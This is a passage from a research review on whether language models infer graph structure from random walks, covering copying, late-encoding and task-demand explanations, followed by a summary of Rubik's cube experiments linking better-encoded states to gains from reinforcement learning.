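Arditi's proposal that the graph is only a by-product of copying could explain the failures. When the walk is in the user's message, the current token when the model answers is a formatting marker instead of the last word of the walk, so an induction circuit would look up the wrong token. The words in the rule's examples also follow formatting tokens instead of their neighbours, so mixing in the previous token would not recreate the grid there. Copying therefore predicts both main results for the open models. But it also predicts that models can't do better on two-step questions than elimination allows, and GPT-6.1-Terra does.

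Neither the probe results of Matsutani and colleagues nor the two-graph experiments of Kowalyshyn and colleagues count against copying. Neighbour mixing alone should give a probe for links some success. Matsutani and colleagues' baseline did not control for this, because it replaced the representations with unrelated random vectors, which contain no such mixture. Kowalyshyn and colleagues tested only the prediction of neighbours.

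The model may also work out the graph too late. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that information in a transformer flows only upwards through the layers. If a model works something out at layer 20, the early layers can't use it when they process later tokens. In their example, a man takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first recommended footwear for a river bank, then said that the bank very probably had a cash machine. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) describes such errors as a race, in which the model goes wrong if the question's tokens draw on the representation of "bank" before it encodes the right meaning.

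If this account is right, copying the grid from a late layer to an earlier one should improve the answers, as it did for many two-hop questions about stored facts. Lepori and colleagues suggest such an intervention but do not try it. Writing the layout down should also help, as written steps do with two-hop questions. Reasoning models' collapse on grids is therefore a problem for this account, unless the models never wrote down a correct layout. A model may also fail to use what it writes down. In a guessing game, Mozer and colleagues saw a Gemini 3 model choose 42 in its written reasoning and then answer "lower" when the user guessed 42.

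Tasks may also hide an ability by making extra demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. One measures the probability the model gives to the correct word after the passage. The other measures it after the question "What word is most likely to come next?", which the model must also understand. Models did worse with the more demanding methods, but the gap was smaller for larger models and those with more training.

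For the graph tasks, this predicts that better models will cope with a delayed answer and that clearer instructions or demonstrations will help. Three of the four reasoning models predicted neighbours well from a walk in the user's message, and demonstrations helped the newer models greatly. But task demands can't fully explain why the Gemini 2.5 models failed on hidden grids, because these models followed the same rules almost perfectly when the prompt gave the layout. Inferring the layout is part of the ability the task is meant to measure.

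Copying is the simplest explanation for the open models' results, but the newer commercial models appear to combine links in a way that simple copying can't. Late encoding remains plausible but largely untested on these graphs.

### Better-encoded states and later training

Encoding a state well can help a model when it trains on a task that requires that state. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes. Each network received the colours of a scrambled cube and had to write a sequence of moves without seeing the cube after each one. Some networks learned only from optimal solutions. Others also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either before training on the solutions or at the same time.

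The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries several solutions to each cube and training favours those that work. The table gives the share of standard 3×3×3 cubes that the networks solved within three moves of the minimum.

| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After more solutions instead | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
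| Colours first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

Linear probes read the cube's colours more accurately from the networks that had learned to predict them. When the researchers replaced the encoded cube with another, these networks were also more likely to choose a good move for the new cube. Like the Othello board edits, this result shows that the networks used the state they encoded.

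Gupta and colleagues also compared 41 networks that had trained for different amounts of time on predicting colours. Those with more accurate probes tended to gain more from reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.80 for the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 for the 3×3×3 cube. Leaving out the networks with the least accurate probes raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. The researchers explain that reinforcement learning works differently in those networks, but they chose which networks to leave out after seeing the results. The networks with more accurate probes had also trained for longer on cubes, which could have helped them in other ways.

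The last row of the table is better evidence, because those networks learned from the same solutions as the ones trained only on moves. The extra task of predicting colours still gave them information about the cube after each move, so the gain could come partly from that information rather than from how they encoded the state. When the total amount of training data was fixed, accuracy was usually highest with about an eighth of it used for predicting colours. Using too much for that task lowered accuracy, because the networks still needed training in choosing moves.

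The cube networks learned how to use a state from millions of examples, whereas a language model reading a new walk has only its prompt to learn from. Demonstrations can make up for some of the missing training, which may be why they improved the answers of Matsutani and colleagues' models without making the graph any easier to read.
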